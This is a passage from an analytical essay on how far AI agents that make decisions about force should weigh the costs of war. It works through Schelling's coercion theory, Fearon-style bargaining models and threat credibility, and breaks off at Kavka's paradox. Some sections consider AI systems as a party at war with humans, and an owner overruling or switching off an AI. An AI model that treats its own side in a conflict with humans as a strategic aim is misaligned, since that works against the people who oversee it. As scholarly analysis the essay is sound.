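# Caring about the costs of war and making credible threats: a design conflict for AI agents

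## Coercion, the costs of war, and why one would want an AI to feel them

States settle many disputes by bargaining under the threat of harm. A government that dreads war will start fewer wars, but an opponent who knows of that dread may demand more from it and doubt its threats. Nuclear strategists have argued over this tension since the Cold War. It is now also a design question for AI, because militaries use AI systems in decisions about force, and the designers of those systems must decide how much weight to give the people a war would kill.

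Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialized in negotiation, illustrated the tension with a proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. An officer accompanies the American president with a case that holds the codes for firing nuclear weapons. Fisher suggested implanting the code in a capsule beside the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher disliked the staff jargon that kept nuclear war at a distance, and he wanted the president to look at one innocent death before ordering tens of millions. His friends in the Pentagon thought the idea was terrible. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that "He might never push the button" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *The Heart of Deterrence*).

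Fisher and his friends agreed that the capsule would make the president less willing to launch. Fisher wanted that effect, but his friends objected to it, presumably because nuclear weapons protect a country only while a possible attacker expects the president to use them. Their worry depends on the attacker knowing about the capsule. If the United States had installed it in secret, the president would have been just as reluctant to launch, but the attacker would have been as afraid as before. Nobody ever tried the scheme, so we can only guess whether a president would have balked.

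### Threats and what gives them force

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening a harm that he can avoid by complying. In the first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling contrasted it with brute force, which means taking something whatever the victim chooses. A landlord uses brute force if he carries a tenant's furniture into the street, and coercion if he shuts off the water and waits for the tenant to leave. Schelling observed in the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, that landlords usually prefer coercion. Bargaining is coercive when at least one side threatens harm if the other refuses its demand.

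A threat makes harm conditional, so the person making it must also assure the target that the harm will not come if they comply. Schelling learned this at home. He had half persuaded one of his children that bad behavior would make him angry when another child pointed out that Daddy was mad already. The threat no longer worked because good behavior could not prevent anger he already felt.

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from doing something, while compellence, a word Schelling introduced, is the use of a threat to make someone do something. A driver who parks across a lane deters the next driver, who must now choose whether to collide. If the second driver wants to compel the first to move, he has to build up so much speed that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can avert the crash. A deterrer can set up the threat and wait, but a compeller has to act first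 and set a deadline. He often has to keep up the punishment until the other side gives in, so he must be able to tolerate it himself. A decision-maker who minds doing harm should therefore find compellence harder than deterrence, because a deterrent threat that works does no damage.

Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes that a party will carry out its threat or stand by its refusal. Pedestrians who cross against the light in front of trucks rely on it. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but the driver brakes if he believes that the pedestrian will not jump back. Schelling concluded that a threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener badly, as long as the other side believes it.

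The truck driver brakes for the pedestrian because he does not want to kill anyone, or to face what follows if he does. Schelling remarked that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, and the same reasoning applies to any decision-maker that gives the damage no weight. Concern for harm therefore makes a party open to coercion. Schelling also said that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out, so what an adversary believes about a decision-maker's values can determine the terms on which a crisis ends, even without any fighting.

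### Why rational parties fight at all

If both sides know that war is costly, it is hard to see why they ever fight one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave this puzzle the form that most later work uses. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each can then expect 30 from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 30, such as an even one. These splits make up the bargaining range. The puzzle remains even when the costs are small, because the two sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever result the war would bring and kept what the fighting destroyed, unless one of them enjoys fighting for its own sake.

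An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to show what keeps them from finding a bargain. Fearon found two answers convincing. The first is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it to get better terms. The second is that they cannot commit to a deal, because one side would later gain by breaking it. He thought a third answer, that some goods cannot be divided, was logically sound but weaker, since states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another.

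In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) illustrate the first answer with an example that also shows how concern for costs can matter. Country B faces country A, which is equally likely to be strong or weak, and B cannot tell which it is. In a war for all the disputed resources, a strong A would win three times in four and a weak A one time in four. If war costs each side, say, 5 percent of the resources, a strong A will accept no less than 70 percent. Because a weak A can pose as a strong one, any settlement sure to keep the peace must give A at least 70 percent whether it is strong or weak, which leaves B with at most 30. If B fights, it wins half the time on average and expects 45 percent after costs. B therefore refuses such a settlement, and the countries may well go to war.

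If B instead counts the cost of war to itself as 50 percent of the resources, while A still counts 5, fighting is worth nothing to B. A low offer would bring B 27.5 percent on average, since only a weak A would accept it and a strong A would fight. B does better to hand over 70 percent and keep 30. B's greater concern for costs therefore prevents war, and a weak A that bluffs gets the same 70 percent as a strong one.

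### Leaders who do not pay

So far each country has been a single actor that takes the gains of war and bears the losses, but a leader's share of the gains often differs from his share of the losses. Fearon noted that some scholars explain war by leaders who enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer its costs. He set that explanation aside to study countries as unified actors, but he called such mechanisms very important empirically. Jackson and Morelli include them among the reasons bargaining fails. In their account, a leader can rationally take his country into a ruinous war, because rationality requires only that he maximize his own payoffs. Political bias, the ratio of a decision-maker's share of war's gains to his share of what is at risk, measures how far those payoffs depart from the country's.

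The example of the territory worth 100 shows why such a leader is readier to fight. If he bears none of the 20 that war costs his country, he values war at 50 and will reject any split that gives his side less. If the other leader is equally sheltered, the even split is the only one that both would accept. If either leader also expects to gain from war, such as through glory or a firmer hold on office, there may be no split that both would accept.

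Nuclear weapons make the gap in risk between leaders and citizens clear. Wellerstein asks whether the people who can launch them have a bunker under a mountain for themselves and their families, and he compares their position to gambling with someone else's money. In the mid-1980s, the physicist and Nobel laureate Owen Chamberlain proposed that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower each send a family member to live in the other. Chamberlain admitted that this was a gimmick, but Wellerstein points out that ordinary citizens and their children were already hostages and that the scheme would only have put their leaders in the same position.

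An AI system is even less exposed to the costs of war than a president in a bunker. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies the case in which AI systems are themselves a warring party, and notes that they may have no civilians, cities or territory. An AI that makes decisions for a country also has no children who could be sent to fight. It cares about the dead only as much as its designers and training make it care. An AI does not crave glory or office, and one that was indifferent to both victory and losses would have no motive for war. The danger is an AI that is instructed to win concessions or territory but whose objectives give no weight to the people who would die in the attempt.

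A cost-internalizing agent weighs the costs of war to affected people as if they were its own, while an uncaring agent gives those costs little or no weight. For Jackson and Morelli, war between rational parties requires at least one side to expect to gain more than it loses. An agent that gives the losses enough weight will not expect a net gain, which is the case for a cost-internalizing agent. Jackson and Morelli make an exception for a party that expects an attack and thinks it better to strike first. One side's concern for costs cannot rule out war when the other side is aggressive, or when each side fears the other.

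### Whose costs

The costs of a war fall on two populations, and an AI could care about the harm to either or both. Concern for each population responds to different things and exposes the AI to different kinds of pressure.

Concern for one's own population restrains a country more when its adversary can do more damage, and hardly at all when the adversary cannot strike back. An enemy who can do damage will try to exploit this concern. Schelling gives the old example of Genghis Khan, who forced captive women, children and old men to march ahead of his army so that the defenders' first victims would be their own people. The standard theory assumes that a country has this concern. An AI that shares it fully, and values the gains as the country does, represents the country faithfully.

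Concern for the adversary's population restrains even a side that has no retaliation to fear. The restraint grows with the power of that side's weapons, because the more terrible a punishment is, the less willing it is to inflict it. Schelling wrote that an adversary's pain does little or nothing to reduce one's own directly. For an agent with this concern, the adversary's pain adds to its own, so carrying out any threat to hurt the adversary would also hurt the agent. Opponents can exploit this concern by putting their own lives at risk. Schelling explains in the same way how Gandhi could stop trains by having his followers lie down on the tracks, since the people running the trains were unwilling to kill them.

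Chamberlain's hostages would have created the second concern artificially, since an American leader with a grandson in Moscow has a private reason to spare the city. Fisher's capsule mixes the two concerns, because the volunteer is a fellow citizen but his death represents the deaths of millions, many of them foreigners.

### What AI systems do now

For now, humans make the decisions and AI systems speed them up. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes military systems that identify forces, route units, collect intelligence and generate possible courses of action. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to give commanders, within minutes, the information for targeting decisions that once took hours or days. Israel has used the systems Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several systems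 that combine battlefield data and give recommendations. None of these systems decides whether to go to war or negotiates terms with an enemy. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is too early to judge the effects of using AI in nuclear forces. France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects that the states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike are the most likely to take dangerous risks with AI.

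A machine's values matter even when a human must approve the decision, because people can rely too heavily on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues tested for this automation bias by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets relied on the algorithm more sensibly than the public did. That is encouraging about training, but a survey exercise for students is very different from a crisis in which a head of government chooses from a list of options drawn up by a machine. If the machine gave no weight to deaths on one side, the list would reflect that before anyone chose from it.

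When does an AI's concern for the costs of war lead an adversary to demand more and doubt its threats more, and how large are these effects? Can a design keep the concern without this weakness?

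## How concern for costs changes the terms of a settlement

Fearon's example of two countries and a territory worth 100 is one case of a general model, which we can use to calculate how far a decision-maker's concern for costs moves the terms of a deal. In the model, A and B divide a good worth 1. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A's population c_A and B's population c_B. On average, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

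B will settle only if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − c_B, so it will leave A at most p + c_B. A will settle only if x is at least its reservation share, p − c_A. The bargaining range lies between these limits, and its width, c_A + c_B, equals the total cost of the war that a deal avoids.

Fearon considered the conditions for this result mild. Both sides must recognize that there is one true probability of victory, neither can like gambling over the good, and the good must be divisible. Costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so they are large when two states have little to gain from each other, even if a war would do little damage. In Goldstein's version, war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the good. If the sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the good, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Fearon's version gives the same figure when war costs each side 0.1, and the examples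 below use those numbers.

### The least that A will accept

An AI that decides for A may weigh these costs differently from A's population. Let b be the weight the AI gives to the war costs of A's population, and let a be the weight it gives to B's welfare. The AI counts the war costs in full if b = 1 and ignores them if b = 0, as a leader in a bunker might. A political bias above 1 corresponds to a b below 1. The weight a ranges from 0, where the AI is indifferent to B, up to but not including 1, where it would value B's welfare as much as A's.

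To this A, a settlement is worth x + a(1 − x), which is its own share plus the weighted share of B. War is worth p − b·c_A + a(1 − p − c_B). A prefers to settle when the settlement is worth at least as much as the war, which after collecting terms means

(1 − a)·x ≥ (1 − a)·p − b·c_A − a·c_B.

Dividing by 1 − a gives A's reservation share:

p − (b·c_A + a·c_B)/(1 − a)

If p = 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, an uncaring A, with a and b both at zero, accepts no less than 0.5. An A that counts its own population's costs in full but cares nothing for B accepts as little as 0.4. If it also gives B's welfare half weight (a = 0.5), it accepts as little as 0.2. A's reservation share reaches zero when a is two-thirds, and at a = 0.75 it is −0.2, so A would cede the whole good to avoid a war. B will concede up to 0.6 in each case, because nothing about B has changed.

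Concern for B weakens A's position in two ways. At a = 0.5, A counts half of B's war costs on top of its own, which raises its total cost of war from 0.1 to 0.15. A also loses less by conceding, because what it gives up goes to B, whose welfare it values. Each unit A concedes lowers its utility by only half a unit, so it will concede 0.3 to avoid a war that would lower its utility by 0.15.

A designer could keep the concern for B's war costs and drop the concern for B's gains. The agent would then grieve for B's dead but place no value on B's holding the territory. Its reservation share is p − b·c_A − a·c_B, which comes to 0.35 if it gives B's costs half weight and 0.3 if it counts them in full, as a cost-internalizing agent in the strict sense does. It concedes more than an agent that cares only about its own side, but at these numbers it has no reason to cede everything. The reservation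 share collapses toward zero when the agent also values B's gains. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models leaders in the narrower way. Political bias adjusts the war costs they suffer, and a state's resolve changes what war is worth to it without changing how it ranks settlements.

A little concern for B's welfare changes the terms only slightly. At a = 0.1, with b still at 1, A's reservation share falls from 0.4 to about 0.38. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) reports a comparable pattern in trade, where the possible outcomes are much like those between selfish parties when altruism is low and both parties have full information.

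The value of the disputed good also matters. Suppose the good is worth half as much but a war over it would kill as many people. Each side's cost then doubles to 0.2 in units of the good. An A that counts only its own population's costs would accept no less than 0.3 of the good, while an A that also gives B's welfare half weight would give up all of it rather than fight. An adversary therefore gains the largest share of the stakes by pressing such an agent over matters that are hardly worth a war, provided the agent believes the adversary would fight over them.

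### More room for a deal

Concern for costs widens the bargaining range. The range runs from 0.5 to 0.6 when A is uncaring, and from 0.2 to 0.6 when A counts its own costs in full and B's welfare at half weight. The newly acceptable deals all give A less than the deals it would have accepted before.

When both sides agree on p, a deal is available in all these cases, so the extra room doesn't affect whether they fight. It matters when they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. An uncaring A insists on at least 0.65, B will leave it no more than 0.6, and they go to war. An A that counts its own population's costs will accept 0.55, so the two can settle. In general, a deal is possible as long as the gap between the two estimates is no larger than the width of the range of deals available when they agree on p. That limit is 0.1 for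 an uncaring A, 0.2 for an A that counts its own costs, and 0.4 for one that also gives B's welfare half weight.

Goldstein expects such gaps to be common in conflicts between humans and AI systems. Nobody has a good way to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and the two sides may analyze the same data differently. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent and put their own chance of winning at 1. If B is that confident and A thinks the sides are evenly matched, the gap is 0.5. B will then leave A no more than 0.1, so A will fight even if it would accept 0.2.

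These results are compatible with *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, which shows that altruism shrinks the set of potential solutions in cooperative bargaining. The set shrinks because altruism makes some divisions inefficient, meaning that another division would suit both parties better. For example, if a husband would rather give his wife something than keep nearly everything, the divisions most favorable to him are ruled out. No division is ruled out in this way in the model here, because a unit of the good is worth the same to A however much it already has, and a is below 1, so A always prefers a larger share.

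### Who makes the last offer

The procedure partly determines where in the bargaining range the parties settle. If B makes a final offer that A must accept or fight over, B offers A exactly its reservation share. If A makes the final offer, it asks for 0.6, the most that B will concede.

A third possibility is that neither side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. In this model, his solution falls halfway between A's reservation share and B's limit. Rasmusen notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) that Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model gives a different justification for the same equal split of the surplus.

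| What A weighs | Reservation share | B makes the final offer | Nash solution | A makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's costs (b = 0, a = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Its own population's costs (b = 1, a = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Its own costs and half of B's welfare (b = 1, a = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Its own costs and three-quarters of B's welfare (b = 1, a = 0.75) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

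When A makes the final offer, its concern does not reduce its share. Even an A that gives B's welfare three-quarters weight prefers a larger share to a smaller one, and it knows that B will accept 0.6. Under the Nash solution, A's share falls by half as much as its reservation share does. Other bargaining models give similar results. In Rasmusen's model, each player chooses how tough to be, more toughness raises the risk that talks break down, and the more risk-averse player gets less. In *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, a player's bargaining power falls with its own altruism and rises with its opponent's.

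To push A down to its reservation share, B has to know that share and be able to make an offer that A can only accept or reject. States can sometimes do the equivalent by moving first. In one of Fearon's models, a state seizes as much of the disputed good as it likes, and the other must either acquiesce or go to war to reverse the seizure. If the first state knows the smallest share its opponent will accept, it takes everything else. For example, if A will accept 0.2 of the territory, B would occupy the other 0.8.

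Both sides have reason to compete for the right to make the offers. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, proved that any crisis negotiation, however complicated, has the same risk of war and the same division of benefits as some ultimatum, meaning a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A state that could choose the procedure would choose an ultimatum or something with the same result. An AI that cares about B's people could therefore protect its own population by arranging to make the offers, without changing its values.

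However, making the final offer does not always prevent war, and an uncaring agent may take too much risk with it. Suppose A makes the final offer but does not know how much war would cost B. The most B will concede is either 0.6 or 0.75, with equal probability. A can ask for 0.6 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 0.75 and risk a war. An uncaring A asks for 0.75, because it expects 0.5 from fighting and so values the gamble at 0.625, the average of 0.75 and 0.5. Its population, which bears the costs of the war, expects only 0.575 from the gamble and would be better off with the certain 0.6. An A that counts its population's costs asks for 0.6.

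B may also fail to use its advantage. In laboratory versions of the final-offer game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing, people often propose an even split, and the average offer is about 40 percent of the money. Responders typically turn down very lopsided offers, which gives a proposer a selfish reason to be generous. Jackson and Morelli remark that a bargainer can gain if the other side knows that an inadequate offer will make the bargainer angry enough to break off talks. An AI could get some of this benefit by sometimes refusing unfair offers, or by threatening to fight over them, but it might then have to carry out a threat when it would rather not.

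Some AI negotiators are poor at exploiting what they know about the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested agents built on language models and found that they could work out what their partner wanted and moved their offers in that direction, but often gained little by doing so. When one agent knew more about its partner than the partner knew about it, the better-informed agent tended to be the one that made concessions for little in return. If B were an agent like these, it would do little to exploit what it knew about the other side. Designers should not count on that lasting, and B could also be a human government, which could exploit that knowledge itself.

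Concern for others can also help the party that has it when others know about it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) reviews models in which evolution can favor such concern because it changes how opponents behave. Those models assume, sometimes implicitly, that everyone can observe a player's preferences. So A can benefit from others seeing its concern in a game where they respond to its generosity, even though B can use the same information to exploit A in the final-offer game.

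Montero's *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games* finds an advantage of this kind when players compete for bargaining partners. If chance decides who makes each proposal and the players are patient enough, the most altruistic player ends up with the highest material payoff, probably because an altruist accepts a smaller share and so the others keep choosing them as a coalition partner. The advantage shrinks as the players become more patient still, and it vanishes if they are perfectly patient. States choosing allies may resemble Montero's players, but two states in a crisis over one territory have no other partner to bargain with.

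### When B has to guess

The analysis so far assumes that B knows what A cares about, but in practice it seldom will. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser describes the dilemma this creates for any state that makes demands. The state wants the largest concession it can get, but larger demands carry a greater risk of war, and it also wants to avoid the costs of war.

Suppose B makes the final offer to A, which is one of two kinds of agent. With probability q, A is caring. It counts its own population's costs in full and B's welfare at half weight, and will accept 0.2. Otherwise A is uncaring and will accept no less than 0.5. B can make a mild offer of 0.5, which both kinds accept, and keep 0.5. Or it can make a harsh offer of 0.2. If A is caring, it accepts and B keeps 0.8. If A is uncaring, it fights and B can expect only 0.4. The harsh offer is therefore worth 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q),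 or 0.4 + 0.4q, to B, which is more than the 0.5 from the mild offer when q is greater than 0.25.

B does not need to think A is probably caring to make the harsh offer, because it gains 0.3 if the offer succeeds and loses only 0.1 if it fails. If the caring type instead counted only its own population's costs and accepted 0.4, B would gain just 0.1 from a successful harsh offer and would need q to exceed one-half.

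Below the threshold of q = 0.25, caring agents benefit from B's uncertainty. B offers everyone 0.5, which is more than twice what a caring A would have accepted. Above the threshold, caring agents get 0.2 and uncaring ones fight. The risk of war is therefore zero below the threshold, jumps to nearly three-quarters just above it, and then falls as caring agents become more common. If a few states in a world of uncaring decision-makers adopted caring AI systems, and adversaries could not tell which states had done so, the immediate effect might be more war. If nearly every state adopted them, there would be little war, but B would impose harsh terms almost every time.

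The uncaring agents in this example fight because B mistakes them for caring ones. War leaves both the agent's population and B with 0.4, whereas a mild offer would have given them 0.5 each. The agent ignores the costs of war, so it values war at 0.5, the same as the mild offer. It therefore has no reason of its own to correct B's mistake, even though its population would benefit.

A caring agent, by contrast, has a reason to pretend to be uncaring, so its statements are unreliable. Fearon analyzed a version of the final-offer game in which the side with private information can first announce anything without penalty. If an announcement could win better terms, every type would make it, so the other side learns nothing from it. Unless the side making the demand chooses at random among several demands, its demand and the risk of war are the same as they would be without the announcement. An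 AI that declares itself ready to fight for half the territory would get no more than one that stays silent, unless it could prove what it values.

The same danger arose in the earlier example from Jackson and Morelli, where B was unsure how strong A was. Goldstein's observations about the opacity of AI systems concern how these systems would perform in a war, but the observations also apply to the systems' values. If even an AI's designers cannot read its goals from its internal workings, and it may behave unexpectedly in new situations, an adversary can easily misjudge it. But an adversary that obtained a copy of the system could make it the same offer many times and see whether it accepts.

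The prediction of war depends heavily on B's offer being final. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, found it odd that in so many models the initial offer is either accepted or leads to war, because in practice states often settle after several rounds of offers and counteroffers. They also saw no clear reason for a state to stop negotiating and fight a war that wastes resources. In their model, the sides can settle peacefully by exchanging offers as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. An uncaring A that is offered 0.2 could reply by demanding 0.5.

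Counteroffers let B learn about A, which may help an uncaring agent and hurt a caring one by revealing that it cares. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studied what states infer from each other's demands when both share in the benefits of avoiding war. A high demand makes a state look more willing to fight for better terms, but does not guarantee that it will get them. Offering a compromise makes the adversary think the state would concede even more, but states make such offers anyway. Such signaling does not depend on risking war and often makes war less likely. A caring AI that opens with a generous proposal may therefore keep the peace but get worse terms because it revealed its willingness to concede.

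### Whose loss it is

A harsh settlement matters to an agent that values B's welfare, but less than it matters to the agent's population. With b = 1 and a = 0.5, A values an even split at 0.75, its own 0.5 plus half of B's 0.5. It values a deal that gives it 0.2 at 0.6. B's harsh offer therefore leaves the agent 0.15 worse off by its own valuation, while its population loses 0.3 of the good. For someone who counts everyone equally, there may be no loss, since the two sides together have 1 under either deal and only 0.8 after a war. But if the good is worth more to people who have little of it, as with food and farmland, the lopsided deal is worse by that standard too, because it harms the losers more than it helps the winners.

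The population that A represents gets 0.2 from the deal, when it could have expected 0.4 from a war after subtracting the costs of fighting. At a = 0.75 its agent gives up everything. Citizens who learned of this would have refused such terms themselves, and would have good grounds to complain that the agent gave up their share for the sake of other people, unless they care about B's people as much as the agent does. If they too would give B's welfare half weight, they would consider a deal at 0.2 no worse than war, and the agent has represented them correctly. They can therefore complain only to the extent that the agent cares about B more than they do.

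An agent that counts only its own population's costs avoids this complaint, because it never accepts a deal that leaves its people worse off than fighting. It may get worse terms than an uncaring agent, 0.4 instead of 0.5 when B has the last word. But the uncaring agent sometimes rejects deals that are better for its people than fighting. If it is offered 0.45, it goes to war, and its people end up with 0.4 on average.

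## Making a threat one would not want to carry out

An agent's concern for costs also affects the threats it can make. Suppose A threatens to bomb B's cities if B occupies a border district, and B occupies it anyway. If bombing cannot recover the district, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat and loses b·c_A + a·c_B in the earlier model. If the bombing and any reprisals cost each side 0.1, and A counts its own population's costs in full (b = 1) and B's welfare at half weight (a = 0.5), A loses 0.15. A then has no reason to bomb, and if B knows A's values, it could work this out before occupying the district.

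An uncaring agent also gains nothing from bombing, but it sees no loss in it. A slight motive, such as a standing order from its government, would be enough to make it carry out the threat. A caring agent needs a motive strong enough to outweigh the deaths.

Human governments have the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. Under the policy of Mutual Assured Destruction, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other in response to an attack. Zagare (2023) objects that the theory behind this policy "does not pass the test of strict logic". Each government had to be sensible enough to heed the other's threat, yet ready to do something ruinous and pointless if its own threat failed to prevent an attack.

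### Ways to make a threat believable

As a graduate student, Schelling read reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, but not the book itself, and had an idea that he quotes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He developed it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A commitment is a step that removes one's option to back down later, or makes backing down worse for oneself.

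An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who keeps advancing will have to fight. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island near the Chinese mainland. They would have been so hard to evacuate under fire that they would have had to resist an attack, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Lawyers hold the party with the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident responsible for it. Schelling observed that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid it.

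A step that binds one to a threat works only if it is hard to undo and the adversary learns of it in time to change course. The adversary must also understand what will follow, control its own forces and have a way to back down. The Greek commander Xenophon put a ravine behind his own men to block their retreat when he faced an attack, but he left the enemy an escape route when he had to charge a hill. Making the step irreversible is often the hardest part. Schelling thought the Soviets would expect an American government to reconsider at the last moment and give them "one more chance". An adversary has the same reason to doubt an AI's threat, because the AI's owner may be able to overrule it or switch it off.

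A caring agent may well want to bind itself, because an attack would also harm people it cares about. Suppose B attacks with probability r if A remains free to hold back, and with a lower probability s if A has bound itself to retaliate. An attack does harm L and retaliation does further harm R, both as A counts them. Binding reduces the expected harm when s(L + R) is less than rL, or

s/r < L/(L + R).

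If retaliation would be as bad as the attack, binding has to cut the chance of an attack by more than half to be worthwhile. If retaliation would be three times as bad, the cut has to be more than three-quarters. For an agent that gives no weight to the harm of retaliating, any reduction is enough. For an agent that does care, the possibility of false alarms means the reduction must be larger still, because the agent might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

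A government can also stake its reputation on a threat. Backing down would then weaken it in later disputes, so it has a reason to retaliate even if the original dispute no longer gives it one. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy announced that if a nuclear missile from Cuba struck any country in the Western hemisphere, the United States would treat it as a Soviet attack on itself and retaliate in full. Schelling noted that this was probably inconsistent with Kennedy's own policy of keeping the response in proportion to the provocation, but he thought the announcement alone must have made it somewhat more likely that a single explosion would lead to all-out nuclear war.

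A reputation matters only if there are later disputes and the opponents in them know how the agent behaved in this one. After an all-out nuclear war, there might be no later disputes. Even if there are, the agent must expect to gain enough from its reputation in them to outweigh the harm of retaliating now. If retaliation costs each side 0.1, an agent that counts only its own population's costs must expect its reputation to gain it at least 0.1 later. An agent that also gives half weight to the welfare of B and of its later opponents needs at least 0.3, because it counts the harm as 0.15 and values each unit it wins from others at only half a unit.

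Cutting communication mainly helps an agent resist threats, although a party that states its demand and then becomes unreachable is also hard to bargain down. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister of Iran, that his obstinacy over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could ruin his country. He reportedly wept, and they could not tell whether he had understood. Schelling compared this to telling a new puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor. Being unreachable protects an agent only if the other side knows its threats will not get through. Otherwise, the other side may make a threat and carry it out. An unreachable agent also misses assurances and offers. An adversary can still use force instead of threats, as the British and American governments did when they helped overthrow Mossadegh in 1953.

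The rationality of irrationality is Schelling's point that being, or seeming, unable to respond sensibly to costs can be an advantage in bargaining. Schelling's example comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks freely past the London police. He carries nitroglycerin in his jacket, keeps one hand on the detonator, and explains that he is safe only because the police believe he would use it. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used a similar tactic on the American diplomat Averell Harriman. Khrushchev said that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus.

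This tactic works only if the adversary believes the act and is sane enough to give way. The act is also hard to keep up. Schelling doubted that a government with a duty to appear responsible could keep looking impetuous about its most important decisions, and he thought that actually becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats. An AI that had shown restraint in earlier crises would find it just as hard to pass as a fanatic. Its government could hand the decision to someone bolder or to a machine that retaliates automatically, but then it would no longer be relying on the caring agent.

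### Threatening a risk

The devices so far aim to convince an adversary that the agent will retaliate. An agent can also threaten to do something that might end in disaster. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. For example, a government might send warships close to those of its adversary. Neither side intends to start a war, but a collision or a frightened officer could start one. The danger grows the longer the ships stay, and either side can end it by withdrawing.

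An agent that would never choose war might still accept a small chance of it, so a threat that creates such a chance can be credible when a threat of certain war is not. But the danger has to come from events that the agent does not fully control, because the adversary would expect it to stop the escalation if it could. This condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Schelling argued that even if Kennedy had promised a measured response in 1962, a single missile from Cuba could still have set off all-out war, because no government can guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

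We can calculate how much risk a side will accept. Suppose it gets W if it wins, Y if it yields and D if there is a disaster. If it stands firm, there is a disaster with probability r, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W + rD, which is at least as good as yielding when

r ≤ (W − Y)/(W − D).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster a side will accept rather than yield. Suppose winning is worth 10 and yielding 0. A disaster would mean losses of 10 for the decision-maker personally, 90 for its whole population and another 100 for the adversary's population.

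| What the decision-maker counts | Cost of disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own personal losses | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Its own population's losses | 90 | 10/100 = 0.1 |
| Both populations' losses | 190 | 10/200 = 0.05 |

An agent that counts both populations' losses still has some leverage. It can credibly take a step that carries a 4 percent chance of disaster, and an adversary with a critical risk below that will give way. But if both sides can keep raising the risk, the agent loses to an adversary that cares less about the losses. One that counts only its own population's losses will accept a risk of 8 percent, and the agent will not. If the adversary knows this, it can win just by showing that it is ready to go that far.

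Valuing the adversary's gains weakens the agent further. If the agent gives half weight to the other population's losses, the disaster counts as a loss of 140 and the agent's critical risk is 10/150, or about 0.07. If it also gives half weight to the adversary's gains, the difference between winning and yielding falls from 10 to 5, and its critical risk drops to about 0.03.

The advantage can shift to an agent that counts both populations' losses when it would lose a lot by yielding. If it would lose 50, perhaps because its own territory is at stake, its critical risk is 60/200, or 0.3, and it will outlast an adversary whose limit is 0.1. As with the terms of a settlement, concern for the losses of war hurts an agent most when little is at stake.

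Low limits on acceptable risk also make crises safer when neither side knows how far the other will go. Two decision-makers who count only their personal losses could push the chance of disaster close to 50% before either gave way. If both counted the losses of both populations, the chance would not go above 5%.

### Kavka's paradox

It might seem simpler for a caring agent to make up its mind to retaliate, and to let the adversary see that it means it. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that an agent that is both rational and good cannot do this, even when it would be the right thing to do. He described what he called a special deterrent situation, in which an agent reasonably and correctly believes four things:

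1. It probably has to intend to harm innocent people, if the offense occurs, in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense.
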